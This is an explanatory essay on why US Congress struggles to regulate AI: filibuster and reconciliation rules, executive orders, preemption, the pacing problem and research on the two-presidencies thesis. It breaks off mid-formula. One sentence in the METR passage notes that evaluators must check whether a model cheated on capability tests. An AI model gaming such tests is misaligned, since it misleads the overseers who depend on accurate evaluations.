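# Gridlock at Home, Freedom Abroad: US Domestic Policy Capacity and the Governance of AI

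## What is the argument that US presidents are gridlocked at home, and why does it matter for AI?

In the United States, a new national law normally needs the approval of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Gridlock is the failure of Congress, which consists of the House and Senate, to act on an issue on the public agenda. Presidents can do much more alone in foreign affairs, where they can negotiate with other governments, command the armed forces and use trade powers that Congress granted long ago. Many people conclude from this that the federal government cannot regulate a fast-moving technology such as artificial intelligence (AI) at home, and that presidents will deal with it through diplomacy, export restrictions and orders to their own officials.

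The general idea is common in newspaper opinion pages. According to a HeraldNet column, "presidents stymied at home often find it easier to maneuver overseas", and an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025) attributes the appeal of foreign policy partly to its lack of "pesky laws and lawyers". Political scientists have debated a more careful version, the two presidencies thesis, since Aaron Wildavsky proposed it in 1966.

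### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

1. Governing a transformative technology requires new rules at home.
2. US institutions make new rules hard to pass and hard to revise.
3. Presidents face fewer obstacles abroad.
4. So US governance of AI will lean on foreign policy and executive action, or will fall short.

People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy accept some form of premise 1. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, oppose strict regulation for now, but they hold that AI powerful enough to bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would have military uses, and that no government would leave such a technology wholly to the market, any more than it would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, goes much further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.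 He wants compulsory testing of the most capable models and a government power to block their release. Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer take the other side and want the government to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. If Thierer is right, gridlock over new AI rules does little harm.

Premise 2 is a claim about procedure, and most of the rest of this section explains the procedures involved. Premise 3 only compares a president's freedom to act abroad with their freedom at home. A president could have much more freedom abroad and still get little done about AI, because the tools available there might be the wrong ones. The words "or will fall short" in premise 4 allow for this possibility.

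Recent events fit premise 4, at least on the surface. In June 2026, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described Congress as "frozen" on AI while the administration, officially opposed to regulating the industry, steered it through export controls, voluntary testing and the terms on which the government buys software. On June 12, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive restricting foreign nationals (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Six days later, Axios reported, the company and the administration were still discussing whether to lift export controls on Anthropic's latest models. Officials were using export controls, a foreign-policy tool, on an American company's newest product.

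### Three parts of domestic policy capacity

To govern a technology, a government needs domestic policy capacity, which is the ability to make rules at home, carry them out, and keep them in force or revise them as conditions change. A government can be good at one of these and bad at another, and the term "gridlock" covers only some of the ways it can fall short.

Rule-making is the part of AI governance that people usually have in mind. Amodei's proposal, for example, would require models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to pass outside tests for four dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law to make such testing compulsory nationwide and to let officials block a release.

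An agency can't carry out an AI testing law without staff who can run the tests. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a single evaluation takes it at least one to two weeks, partly because several people have to check whether the model cheated. Winter and Bullock think that recruiting the experts and setting up secure testing would take years, so they argue for starting before anyone agrees on what the rules should be.

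The rules also have to last, or change, as needed. Some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a threshold based on training does not count. Someone therefore has to be able to change the threshold. But if officials can easily update a rule, their successors can often easily scrap it.

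### How a bill becomes law

The House has 435 members, who serve two-year terms, and the Senate has 100, who serve six-year terms. Any member can introduce a bill. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes what usually happens next. The bill first goes to a committee that specializes in its subject. Many bills go no further, because each committee receives far more than it can examine and its chair chooses which ones get attention. If the chair chooses a bill, the committee may hold hearings, vote on changes at a session called a markup, and then decide by majority vote whether to send it to the full chamber.

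In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely control which bills come to a vote, and a majority that holds together can pass one quickly. In the Senate, no rule lets a simple majority end debate on most questions, so opponents can filibuster a bill by keeping debate open indefinitely, or merely threatening to. To end a filibuster, at least 16 senators sign a motion for "cloture", and the Senate votes on it two days of session later. If three-fifths of the Senate agree, usually 60 of the 100 senators, the bill gets at most 30 more hours and then a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. The main obstacle is therefore getting the 60 votes, and supporters may have to do so twice, because opponents can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill.

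Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it rarely succeeds, so legislators usually try to accommodate the president earlier.

Budget reconciliation avoids the filibuster. Congress first adopts a budget resolution instructing certain committees to change laws on spending, revenue or the debt limit. Senate rules cap debate on the resulting bill at 20 hours, so its supporters don't need 60 votes to end debate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* counts 29 such bills since 1980. Of these, 24 became law, on average 148 days after the budget resolution, and presidents vetoed four of the other five.

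But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or that changes them in a way "merely incidental" to its real purpose, and waiving the objection again takes 60 votes. Money to hire AI testers might get through, but a bare requirement that companies submit their models for testing almost certainly would not, because its purpose is safety and any effect on the budget is incidental.

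### Acting without a new statute

An executive order is a president's written directive to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*), but lawyers accept the authority to issue them as part of the office. Each order must rest on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. Within those limits, it has the force of law without a vote. It cannot authorize spending that Congress has not appropriated, and any later president can revoke it.

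The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example of presidents repeatedly reversing their predecessors' policies. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in 2009. The Trump administration has likewise rescinded AI requirements dating from Joe Biden's presidency.

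Agency rules are more durable but slower to make. Congress often legislates in general terms and leaves the detail to a federal agency, a practice called delegation. Because the resulting rules bind companies much as a statute does, Congress controls how agencies write them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and issues a final rule that responds to them. *Rulemaking Process*, the Department of Agriculture's guide to its own practice, says this takes "one to multiple years". Delegation spares Congress the work of revising the rules, but revision is in principle no quicker, because an agency must generally use the same procedure to amend or repeal a rule as it used to issue it. *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), from Harvard's environmental and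 energy law program, cites a 2015 Supreme Court decision for this requirement.

States also make law, and several have acted first on AI. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws requiring some transparency from developers of frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems. A state law can affect companies' practices well beyond the state, since a company may find it simpler to do the same thing everywhere. The consultancy ML Strategies (2026) reported in February that observers widely saw California's law, SB 53, as setting a de facto national standard.

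In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which was meant to halt state-by-state regulation of AI and prepare for preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In May 2026 *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, described the effort as still incomplete. A preemption statute would also have to get past a filibuster, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* notes. The 60-vote threshold therefore makes it harder for Congress to override state AI rules as well as to pass federal ones.

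### Treaties and executive agreements

Presidents commit the country abroad mainly through treaties and executive agreements. A treaty binds the United States only if two-thirds of the senators voting approve it, a higher bar than cloture. Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* explains that an executive agreement does not need that vote. This exemption is much of what people mean when they say that a president faces fewer obstacles abroad.

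Many treaties and executive agreements need legislation before US courts can enforce their provisions, as the Congressional Research Service (2015) noted in an earlier edition of the same report. Suppose a president agreed with China that each country would inspect the other's largest AI training runs. Unless an existing statute gave the president the power to send inspectors into an American company, the president would probably have to ask Congress for it, and the bill, like most, would need 60 votes in the Senate.

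### The pacing problem

Lawmaking is slow for every technology, often for good reason. Amodei, who is impatient with it, concedes that governments "have grave powers" and usually should not use them hastily. A bridge safety standard that takes four years to write will still suit the bridges being built when it comes into force, but an AI standard is less certain to stay relevant that long. Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than legal institutions can adapt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns of a rule that "assumes a world that no longer exists by the time the rule arrives".

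METR's measurements give a rough idea of the pace. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5, which METR added to its list in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its set of tasks could no longer support them. In nine months, the best systems had gone from about two hours to roughly the limit of the test.

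The tasks are mostly in software and are tidier than real work, so the time horizon does not directly measure danger or economic value. But METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it grows about elevenfold in two years, which is a normal amount of time for an agency to spend on a single rule.

Moving sooner does not fully solve the problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the pacing problem with the Collingridge dilemma, named for David Collingridge's 1980 work. Governments can steer a technology early on, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it is entrenched and hard to change. Amodei says Anthropic asked only for transparency laws at first because of this dilemma, since nobody in 2023 and 2024 could say exactly what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might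 have missed the worst of them. A government in that position will make some mistakes whenever it acts and needs to be able to correct them, so the argument about gridlock has to cover revising rules as well as passing them.

### The party line-up in December 2026

Donald Trump, a Republican, is president until January 2029. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that the Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 3, 2026, and will control them from January 2027. The country will then have divided government, meaning that the president's party does not control both the House and the Senate.

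Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, compares the new seat numbers with the thresholds. The Senate figure includes two independents who sit with the Democrats, and NBC News estimated the House figure.

| Step | Votes needed if all members vote | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
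| Override a veto, House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Even if the Democrats avoided the filibuster through reconciliation or abolished it, the president could still veto their bills. Some of the specialists Stevenson interviewed still saw chances to pass legislation. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies gridlock, thought that a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might win a dozen or more. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute said that coalitions large enough to override a veto no longer looked inconceivable, particularly for bills that return power from the presidency to Congress.

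The new Senate majority can also block the president's nominees without help from the House. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center expects the Senate to consider almost no nominees over the next two years, which could leave agencies without confirmed leaders while those agencies decide what to do about AI.

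## Do presidents achieve more abroad than at home?

Political scientists have spent sixty years testing premise 3 of the argument, that presidents face fewer obstacles abroad. *The Two Presidencies* (Wildavsky 1966) began this research. It found that between 1948 and 1964, Congress enacted about 65 percent of presidents' proposals on foreign and defense policy but only 40 percent of their domestic ones. Wildavsky wrote that the country "has one president, but it has two presidencies", and that the one for foreign affairs was much stronger.

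Wildavsky expected a gap for several reasons. The president commands the armed forces and receives reports from diplomats and intelligence agencies that most members of Congress never see. *Revisiting the Two Presidencies* (Marshall and Pacelle, 2005) explains that during the Cold War, politicians of both parties largely agreed on how to protect the country but disagreed far more about domestic policy. A single failure abroad could also be catastrophic, so presidents could not neglect foreign policy. Few people lobbied against them on it, and Wildavsky described the interest groups in the field as "weak, unstable, and thin rather than dense".

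His figures count adopted policies, whether or not they worked. In his account, presidents usually struggle to win congressional support for their domestic programs, but they nearly always get support for their foreign policy, where the problem is finding a viable policy. A war can fail even if Congress backs the president in every vote on it.

### Counting votes in Congress

Scores of later studies examined roll calls, the recorded votes of the House and Senate, and most found little or no gap. Canes-Wrone, Howell and Lewis (2008) review this work in *Toward a Broader Understanding of Presidential Power* before disagreeing with its conclusion. Lee Sigelman examined the votes that the publisher Congressional Quarterly listed as each year's key votes from 1957 to 1978, and found that presidents did no better on foreign policy than on domestic policy. George Edwards excluded unanimous votes,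 which are a poor guide to influence, and found no gap under Jimmy Carter or Ronald Reagan. Jeffrey Cohen tracked what happened to proposals in State of the Union addresses from 1861 to 1970, and concluded that the gap had disappeared by Lyndon Johnson's presidency.

In 1989 Wildavsky, writing with Duane Oldfield, conceded that his thesis was "time and culture bound". They attributed the gap to values about foreign policy that Americans shared in the 1950s.

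Wildavsky had predicted that presidents would succeed more often on foreign policy than on domestic policy, and that their success rate on foreign policy would be high. *The Demise of the Two Presidencies* (Fleisher, Bond and colleagues, 2000) found that only presidents whose party was in the minority still did consistently better on foreign votes than on domestic ones. It also found that presidents' success on foreign and defense votes had been falling since Reagan's second term, and that members of the opposition party were increasingly voting along party lines on these subjects too.

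Some of the null results deserve less weight than others. *The One President Thesis*, an article in the Cornell Policy Review, compares the Senate majorities behind major foreign and domestic laws from 1945 to 2004 and reports almost no difference. But the comparison leaves out every bill that failed and doesn't account for what the president wanted, so it is weak evidence about presidential power.

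Even the better roll-call studies have a problem, because presidents choose which votes to take a position on. In 2009, a year of hard legislative fights, Barack Obama was on the winning side in a record 96.7 percent of the Senate votes on which he had taken a clear position. Sarah Binder attributed this to Obama having taken positions on relatively few votes and probably having picked ones he could win.

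Mack, DeRouen and Lanoue (2011), in *Foreign Policy Votes and Presidential Support in Congress*, tried to correct for this. They collected Congressional Quarterly's key votes from 1953 to 2003, about 700 in each chamber. Presidents had taken a position on roughly two-thirds of them. A simple regression, using only those votes, showed no advantage for presidents on international questions. Mack and his coauthors then estimated two equations together, one for whether the president takes a position and one for the share of the chamber that votes the president's way. With this correction, an advantage appeared:

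| | Domestic and foreign votes at their average mix | International votes |
|---|---|---|
| President takes a position, House | 72% | 87% |
| President takes a position, Senate | 65% | 78% |
| Predicted support, House | 38% | 45% |
| Predicted support, Senate | 35% | 42% |

The correction matters because presidents tend to take positions when their prospects are good, and they are more selective about domestic votes. Suppose a president takes a position on only the six most promising of ten domestic votes, but on nine of ten foreign policy votes. The average success rates could be the same even though the president would do better on foreign policy if required to take a position on every vote.

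However, the method relies partly on the assumption that a re-election year affects a president's willingness to take a position but does not directly affect how members of Congress vote. This is questionable, because members of the other party have an obvious reason to be less helpful in such a year. Presidents' choices about when to take a position may hide a gap between their foreign and domestic success in roll calls, but any real gap is probably much smaller than Wildavsky's 25 points.

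### Why presidents may have power that votes do not record

Canes-Wrone and her coauthors have a more basic objection to roll calls as a measure of presidential success. If Congress lets the president decide most foreign policy, the president's greatest successes never come to a vote. They give three reasons to expect Congress to leave these decisions to the president.

In foreign affairs, presidents can act before Congress does. They can send forces, open negotiations or sign an executive agreement, and Congress then has to respond to a situation that already exists. Alexander Hamilton wrote in the 1790s that the president could establish "an antecedent state of things" that would weigh on the legislature's decision. Presidents can also act first at home, but foreign crises give them more occasions to do so, and foreign commitments are harder to undo. A member of Congress who opposed sending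 troops may hesitate to bring them home early, because the public has rallied behind the president or because retreat would damage the country's reputation.

Presidents also know more than Congress about foreign affairs. The executive branch collects most of the information about foreign governments, negotiations and covert operations, and presidents can decide how to present it. In 2006 Peter Hoekstra, a House Republican, complained that Congress should not have to play "Twenty Questions" with a Republican administration to learn about its antiterrorism programs. In domestic policy, members of Congress can see a program's effects in their own districts and get independent assessments from interest groups. The president's advantage therefore depends on who holds the information, and companies hold much of the information about AI.

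The third reason is electoral. Voters hold the president responsible for war and peace, but they seldom choose a representative on foreign policy, so members of Congress with little time gain more from working on domestic issues. Interest groups strengthen this incentive because they watch domestic policy closely and tell voters what their representatives have done. Canes-Wrone and colleagues cite a ranking of issues by the number of groups active on them, in which only three of the top thirty had much to do with foreign policy: defense, immigration and China's trade status.

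All three advantages give Congress reasons to delegate, either openly, by passing a law that gives the president discretion, or tacitly, by letting a president's action stand. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, whose work Canes-Wrone and colleagues use, found that Congress had delegated the most authority, with the fewest constraints, in foreign affairs and in space and technology. The number of foreign policy laws fell from 162 in the 1947–48 Congress to 44 in the 1995–96 Congress, and their share of all laws fell by more than half.

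If Congress hands over the foreign policy questions on which it trusts the president, or at least does not care to fight, those that still reach the floor will be more contentious. A president could then gain power over foreign policy as a whole while losing a larger share of the remaining votes, which would make roll calls a misleading measure of that power.

This argument is a little too convenient, because defenders of the thesis could count high support in Congress as evidence for it and explain away low support as a result of delegation. To make the claim testable, Canes-Wrone and colleagues needed to study decisions that Congress could not easily delegate or that were themselves about delegation.

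### Budgets and the design of agencies

The Constitution requires Congress to appropriate money by law, so presidents have to ask for it in foreign policy as in everything else. For each agency and year, Canes-Wrone and colleagues compared the percentage change in funding that the president requested with the percentage change that Congress enacted. Their measure of the president's success is:

success = −|% change requested − % change enacted|

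The best possible score is zero. If a president asks for a 10 percent increase and Congress provides 4 percent, the score is −6 percentage points. An unwanted increase counts against the president as much as an unwanted cut.

Canes-Wrone and colleagues analyzed 607 agency-years of data, from fiscal year 1969 to fiscal year 2000. After controlling for party control of Congress, war, the deficit and differences between presidents, they found that enacted appropriations were about 8 percentage points closer to the president's request for foreign and defense agencies than for domestic ones.

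In their example, an agency spent $1 billion the year before, so 8 points equal $80 million. Suppose the president requests $1.1 billion each for a domestic agency and a foreign policy agency of that size. If Congress leaves the domestic agency at $1 billion, it misses the request by 10 points, or $100 million. With the average difference of 8 points, it would miss the request for the foreign policy agency by 2 points, or $20 million.

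The advantage is about as large as the one presidents get from their own party controlling Congress, which is estimated in the same analysis at 7 to 10 points, with more uncertainty. It also appears in a period when most roll-call studies had found the two-presidencies effect fading or gone. However, the test leaves out entitlements such as Social Security, and it is not designed to capture war funding, which Congress often provides through separate bills. Presidents may request what they expect to get, although Canes-Wrone and colleagues found similar results when they tried to allow for that. Foreign and defense budgets may also change less from year to year, which would bring requests and appropriations closer together whatever the president's influence.

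The second test concerned the design of new agencies. How much control a president has over an agency depends partly on how politicians set it up. In 2002, for example, George W. Bush first resisted a new homeland security department, preferring an office he had created. When pressure for a department grew, he proposed one but insisted on more power over its staff, spending and information than a rival Senate plan allowed. Republican gains in that year's elections helped settle the dispute in Bush's favor.

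Canes-Wrone and colleagues examined 407 agencies that Congress or the executive branch had created from 1946 to 2000, of which 98 dealt with foreign or defense policy. They counted four features that make an agency easier for a president to direct:

- One administrator heads it, instead of a commission.
- The law does not require a balance of Republicans and Democrats among its leaders.
- Its leaders have no fixed terms, so the president can remove them at any time.
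- It is part of a cabinet department or the Executive Office of the President.

More than half of the agencies had all four features. A foreign policy agency was 27 percentage points more likely to have them than a domestic one, with the other variables in the model held at their averages. The difference by origin was even larger, as agencies that Congress created by statute were about 40 percentage points less likely to have all four than those created by executive action.

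The result depends heavily on who controls Congress. Canes-Wrone and colleagues write that the difference between foreign and domestic agencies diminishes slightly under unified government, when the president's party controls both chambers. Their estimates imply a bigger change. In the model behind the 27-point figure, the coefficient for foreign agencies is 0.77, but the adjustment for unified government is −0.93, which eliminates the difference. A second version, which allows for differences between individual presidents, gives 0.67 and −0.53, leaving very little difference. These estimates are imprecise, but like the roll-call findings of Fleisher and colleagues, they suggest that presidents' advantage in foreign policy is clearest when the other party controls Congress.

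Marshall and Pacelle studied executive orders from 1953 to 1997 and found that the share of congressional seats held by the president's party affected the number of domestic orders but not the number of foreign ones. This suggests that presidents consider their strength in Congress when making domestic policy, even when they act without a vote. Canes-Wrone and colleagues cite work by William Howell, a co-author, showing that members of Congress are less likely to amend or overturn a president's foreign directives than domestic ones. They also cite a study by Jeff Yates and Andrew Whitford that found that the Supreme Court defers more to presidents on foreign policy.

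Together, the budget, agency and executive-order results support premise 3 more strongly than the roll calls count against it. But they only compare presidents' influence over foreign policy with their influence over domestic policy. A president might have a large advantage in foreign policy and still be unable to get other governments to cooperate. Influence also doesn't make the resulting policy good. When Canes-Wrone and colleagues contrast Bush's disappointments at home with his record abroad, they include the decision to invade Iraq in that record. The decision shows that Bush could get what he wanted, but none of these tests measures whether the invasion achieved its aims.

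### Bipartisanship and polarization after the Cold War

Canes-Wrone and colleagues use two data sets that end in 2000. The parties have moved much further apart since then, and Wildavsky's original explanation relied on them agreeing about foreign policy.

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, has measured how far that agreement has declined. The data set in Tama (2021), *Important Congressional Votes, 1991-2020*, covers both foreign and domestic legislation and leaves out minor and symbolic votes. In an interview with Grossmann (2024), *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan*, Tama gave the share of important Senate votes on which a majority of Democrats and a majority of Republicans voted together:

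| Important Senate votes | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 73% | 54% |
| Domestic policy | 67% | 38% |
| Difference | 6 points | 16 points |

Agreement fell in both areas but fell further at home, so the difference between them grew. A reader would conclude from the top row alone that polarization was ending the second presidency, but from the bottom row alone that the second presidency was reviving.

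Donald Trump's first term fits the general decline in bipartisanship, though more clearly in the Senate than in the House. According to Democracy Digest's *Cooperation in a Polarized Age*, majorities of both parties voted together on 49 percent of important foreign policy roll calls in the House from 1991 to 2020, and on 53 percent in the Senate. Under Trump the rates were 48 percent in the House and 43 percent in the Senate. Democracy Digest calls this "rather steady", which is accurate for the House but understates the drop in the Senate. Tama's more recent study of policy toward Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which American University summarizes in *Jordan Tama, Bipartisanship Put to the Test*, describes party-line disputes, splits within each party and limited cooperation between them.

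Tama explains why some foreign issues divide the parties and others do not. Climate change is polarized because the debate is largely about government regulation of the economy, on which liberals and conservatives already disagree, and because business and environmental groups pull the parties in opposite directions. Policy toward China has no obvious liberal or conservative position, and both parties have become hawkish. AI could follow either pattern, depending on whether members of Congress see a bill as regulation of business or as competition with China.

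Bipartisanship does not always mean deference to the president. Both parties can unite against the White House, which Tama, in an essay for the Social Science Research Council, calls "anti-presidential bipartisanship". His *Bipartisanship in a Polarized Age* gives the example of sanctions on Russia and Iran, which bipartisan majorities pushed through although presidents had resisted them in whole or in part. Trump met similar opposition in his first term. House Republicans voted with him on 92 percent of roll calls and Senate Republicans on 87 percent, yet *Loyal Allies or Stubborn Establishment?*, a study of his foreign policy in Congress, notes that some of his most prominent defeats were on international issues.

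These cases complicate the electoral mechanism. Canes-Wrone and colleagues reason that members of Congress leave foreign policy to the president because voters do not hold them responsible for its results. Tama argues that the same fact can tempt members to intervene. A member whom voters judge only on positions can vote for harsh sanctions that please constituents, and leave the president to deal with a foreign government that walks out of talks in response.

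A president's success abroad probably depends partly on whether the policy is hawkish or dovish. William Bendix, Grossmann's other guest, finds that hawks usually beat doves in Congress whoever is president. If so, a president who wants to be tough with an adversary may look powerful mainly because Congress already agrees, and one who wants to negotiate restraint will have less power than the "two presidencies" thesis suggests.

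Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, thinks polarization frees presidents to act abroad and makes their actions there less durable. In Myrick (2026), *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about her 2025 book, she describes a survey experiment with 4,000 Americans before the 2024 election. She asked half to imagine Kamala Harris as president in an international crisis and half to imagine Donald Trump. Respondents tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. Presidents with a loyal party behind them therefore have less to fear from voters when a policy goes badly. Myrick also argues that a more polarized Congress is worse at checking presidents, who become more willing to make and break commitments on their own.

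Her main case is the nuclear agreement that Obama negotiated with Iran. White House officials at first expected some moderate Republicans to support it. But the talks became a partisan issue as the Republican presidential primary approached, and Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal. Obama was able to conclude the agreement without Congress or bipartisan support, but Trump was later able to withdraw from it.

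A more recent example also involves Iran. Myrick said in April 2026 that Trump had so far faced no real constraint from Congress or the public in entering a war with the country. Most Republicans supported the war, even though it fit poorly with Trump's "America First" campaign. She does not think foreign policy has become as partisan as everything else. Sanctions, defense spending and investment in technological competitiveness still draw support from both parties, and foreign policy divides American parties less than it divides those of South Korea, Taiwan or Israel.

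### Is the gap closing from the domestic side?

Trump's second term challenges the assumption in most of this research that presidents are weaker at home than abroad. In his first 100 days back in office, Trump bypassed Congress by signing 143 executive orders, while Congress enacted only five laws, a record low. In July 2025, Republicans, who controlled both chambers, used reconciliation to avoid the filibuster and pass much of his domestic program in one law.

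Several scholars see a fundamental change in how presidents use power. Edwards (2026), in *Introduction to Understanding the Early Trump 47 Presidency*, writes that Trump has pushed past limits that constrained earlier presidents. Edwards had previously found no sign of two presidencies in the votes of the Carter and Reagan years. King (2025), in *Governing by Decree*, describes a strategy of shifting power from Congress to the executive, partly through executive orders. The textbook *The Presidency and Domestic Policy* now covers unilateral methods that it calls "normally reserved for the foreign policy arena".

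Trump has also weakened some of the legal features that made domestic agencies harder to direct. Members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs, serve fixed terms. *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In*, from Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, reports that Trump removed one member, Cathy Harris, in February 2025. Another member's term ended that month, and the board had too few members to issue decisions until October. A fixed term offers little protection if a president can ignore it, so a count of agencies by legal design, like the one Canes-Wrone and colleagues made, would now overstate the independence of domestic agencies.

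Presidents' power abroad has been growing too, so the gap between what they achieve abroad and at home has not necessarily closed. Koh (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, traces a long rise in unilateral presidential action that has made the country prone to "forever wars", and argues that the most aggressive legal claims for such power came in Trump's two terms. In 2025 and early 2026, US forces struck Iran and captured the president of Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro, without authorization from Congress. Few of these military actions are likely to reach a court, but domestic orders usually affect companies, states or employees who can sue, and a judge can block an order within days of its signing.

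The available data also do not settle whether presidents achieve more abroad than at home. Tama's data on votes end in 2020 and measure agreement between the parties, not presidential success. Counting executive orders would not help much either, because presidents differ in what they issue as orders. Obama issued fewer formal orders but used other kinds of directive to the same effect, while Trump has issued orders for things that earlier presidents would have put in a memorandum or even a press release.

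The Congress elected in November 2026 will provide a better test. Democrats won both chambers, NPR reported, and if the pattern in the older research holds, the gap should widen once they take over in January 2027. Republicans will then no longer be able to pass Trump's program through reconciliation, and Democratic leaders will decide which of his bills get a vote. He can still issue domestic orders, but only under powers he already has. His powers to negotiate and to command the armed forces will not change.

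## How gridlocked is Congress, and what causes it?

Premise 2 of the argument is that US institutions make new rules hard to pass and revise. The simplest test is to count the laws Congress enacts. According to Roll Call's *What if Congress isn’t hopelessly locked in partisan gridlock?*, each two-year Congress enacted about 828 laws in the 1950s and only 339 in the decade or so before 2022. But laws have also become much longer, averaging 2.3 pages in the 1950s and 24.5 pages in the 116th Congress (2019–20), which enacted more pages of law than any other since the data begin in 1947.

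Leaders now pack many measures into one bill, so counting laws gives the huge reconciliation law of July 2025 the same weight as a law naming a post office. Counting pages is not much better. The spending package for fiscal year 2021 ran to 2,126 pages, more than double the previous year's, mostly because of pandemic provisions. Neither count reflects how much Congress left undone.

### Measuring unfinished business

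Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, measures gridlock as a share of the issues that Congress might have dealt with. The method has four steps:

1. Read the unsigned editorials that the New York Times published during a Congress, and list every legislative issue they discuss. An issue counts whether the newspaper favored or opposed action, as Brookings' *3 Charts that Capture the Rise in Congressional Gridlock* explains.
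2. Keep the issues that drew four or more editorials. These are the "salient" ones.
3. Use news coverage and congressional documents to find out whether Congress and the president acted on each salient issue before that Congress ended.
4. Divide the number of unresolved salient issues by the total.

The Congress of 2001–02 faced 35 salient issues and left 12 of them (34 percent) unresolved. Eight of the 35 arose from the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress acted on all eight. Without them, the unresolved share would have been 12 of 27, or 44 percent.

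| Congress | Party control | Salient issues unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Divided, except for a few months | 34% |
| 2003–04 | Republican | 60% |
| 2009–10 | Democratic | A little over 40% |
| 2011–12 | Republican House, Democratic Senate and president | 71% |

Binder's gridlock scores fluctuate, but they have trended upward since 1947. The score for 2011–12, 71 percent, was the highest in the series, about level with 1999–2000. A Brookings summary rounded it up to 75 percent. Binder thinks 71 percent understates the problem because her method gives weak laws full credit. For example, Congress traditionally funded highways for several years at a time. In 2012 it funded them for only two and avoided the question of how to keep the highway fund solvent, but Binder still had to count the issue as resolved.

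Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, had a language-model agent follow similar steps for each Congress from 2013 to 2024. For 2019–20, the agent identified ten issues and found at least one new law on six of them, which gives a gridlock score of 40 percent.

The scores of 71 and 40 percent, eight years apart, do not show that gridlock fell, because they were measured differently. The agent searched all Times articles, not just editorials, and sorted them into broad topics such as "Climate Change" and "Healthcare Policy". It counted a topic as resolved if Congress passed one law on any part of it. "Tech Regulation and Privacy" counted as resolved, although Congress passed no general privacy law in those two years. With only ten topics, a single doubtful judgment can change the score by 10 points. Loffredo and Yun had to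 remove unrelated bills by hand, and they offer the scores as a demonstration of their tool, not as a replication.

The gap shows how much a gridlock score depends on how finely the researcher divides the agenda and how much a law must do to count as addressing an issue. Binder made these choices roughly consistently across 65 years of data, so the upward trend is more informative than any single score. But an unresolved issue such as immigration can return to the agenda in the next Congress and count as a failure again, which complicates even the trend.

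The public wants many of the laws that Congress fails to pass. *Collective Representation in Congress* (2025) compares surveys with Congress's decisions on 103 important issues from 2006 to 2022. Congress did what the majority of the public wanted on 55 percent of them. In most of the other cases, it failed to pass a popular bill. The House was more likely to pass a bill when more of the public supported it, but public support made no difference in the Senate.

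### Whose vote decides?

Keith Krehbiel's "pivotal politics" model is the best-known explanation of why a majority is not enough. In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel argues that the decisive vote on a bill is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority.

Suppose the 100 senators line up by how strictly they want to regulate some technology, from senator 1, who wants the strictest rules, to senator 100, who wants none. Policies use the same scale, so senator 54's favorite policy is 54. Each senator votes for whichever of two policies is closer to their favorite. The president is at the lax end, and the House has the same spread of opinion as the Senate.

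Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. If senators are numbered from 1, who favors the strictest rules, to 100, who favors the laxest, supporters of laxer rules need senators 41 through 100. Supporters of stricter rules need senators 1 through 60, but the president will veto their bill, so they also need senators 61 through 67 to reach the two-thirds of the Senate required to override the veto.

Any policy from 41 to 67, a range called the gridlock interval, is therefore stuck. If the existing policy is 60, for example, 54 senators would prefer 50, but senator 67 would not, so the policy stays at 60.

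Outside the interval, the model predicts action. In Callander and Krehbiel (2012), *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, the senator in the middle of the line proposes the bill. If *q* is the existing policy, *m* the middle senator's favorite, and *l* and *r* the lower and upper ends of the interval, the new policy is:

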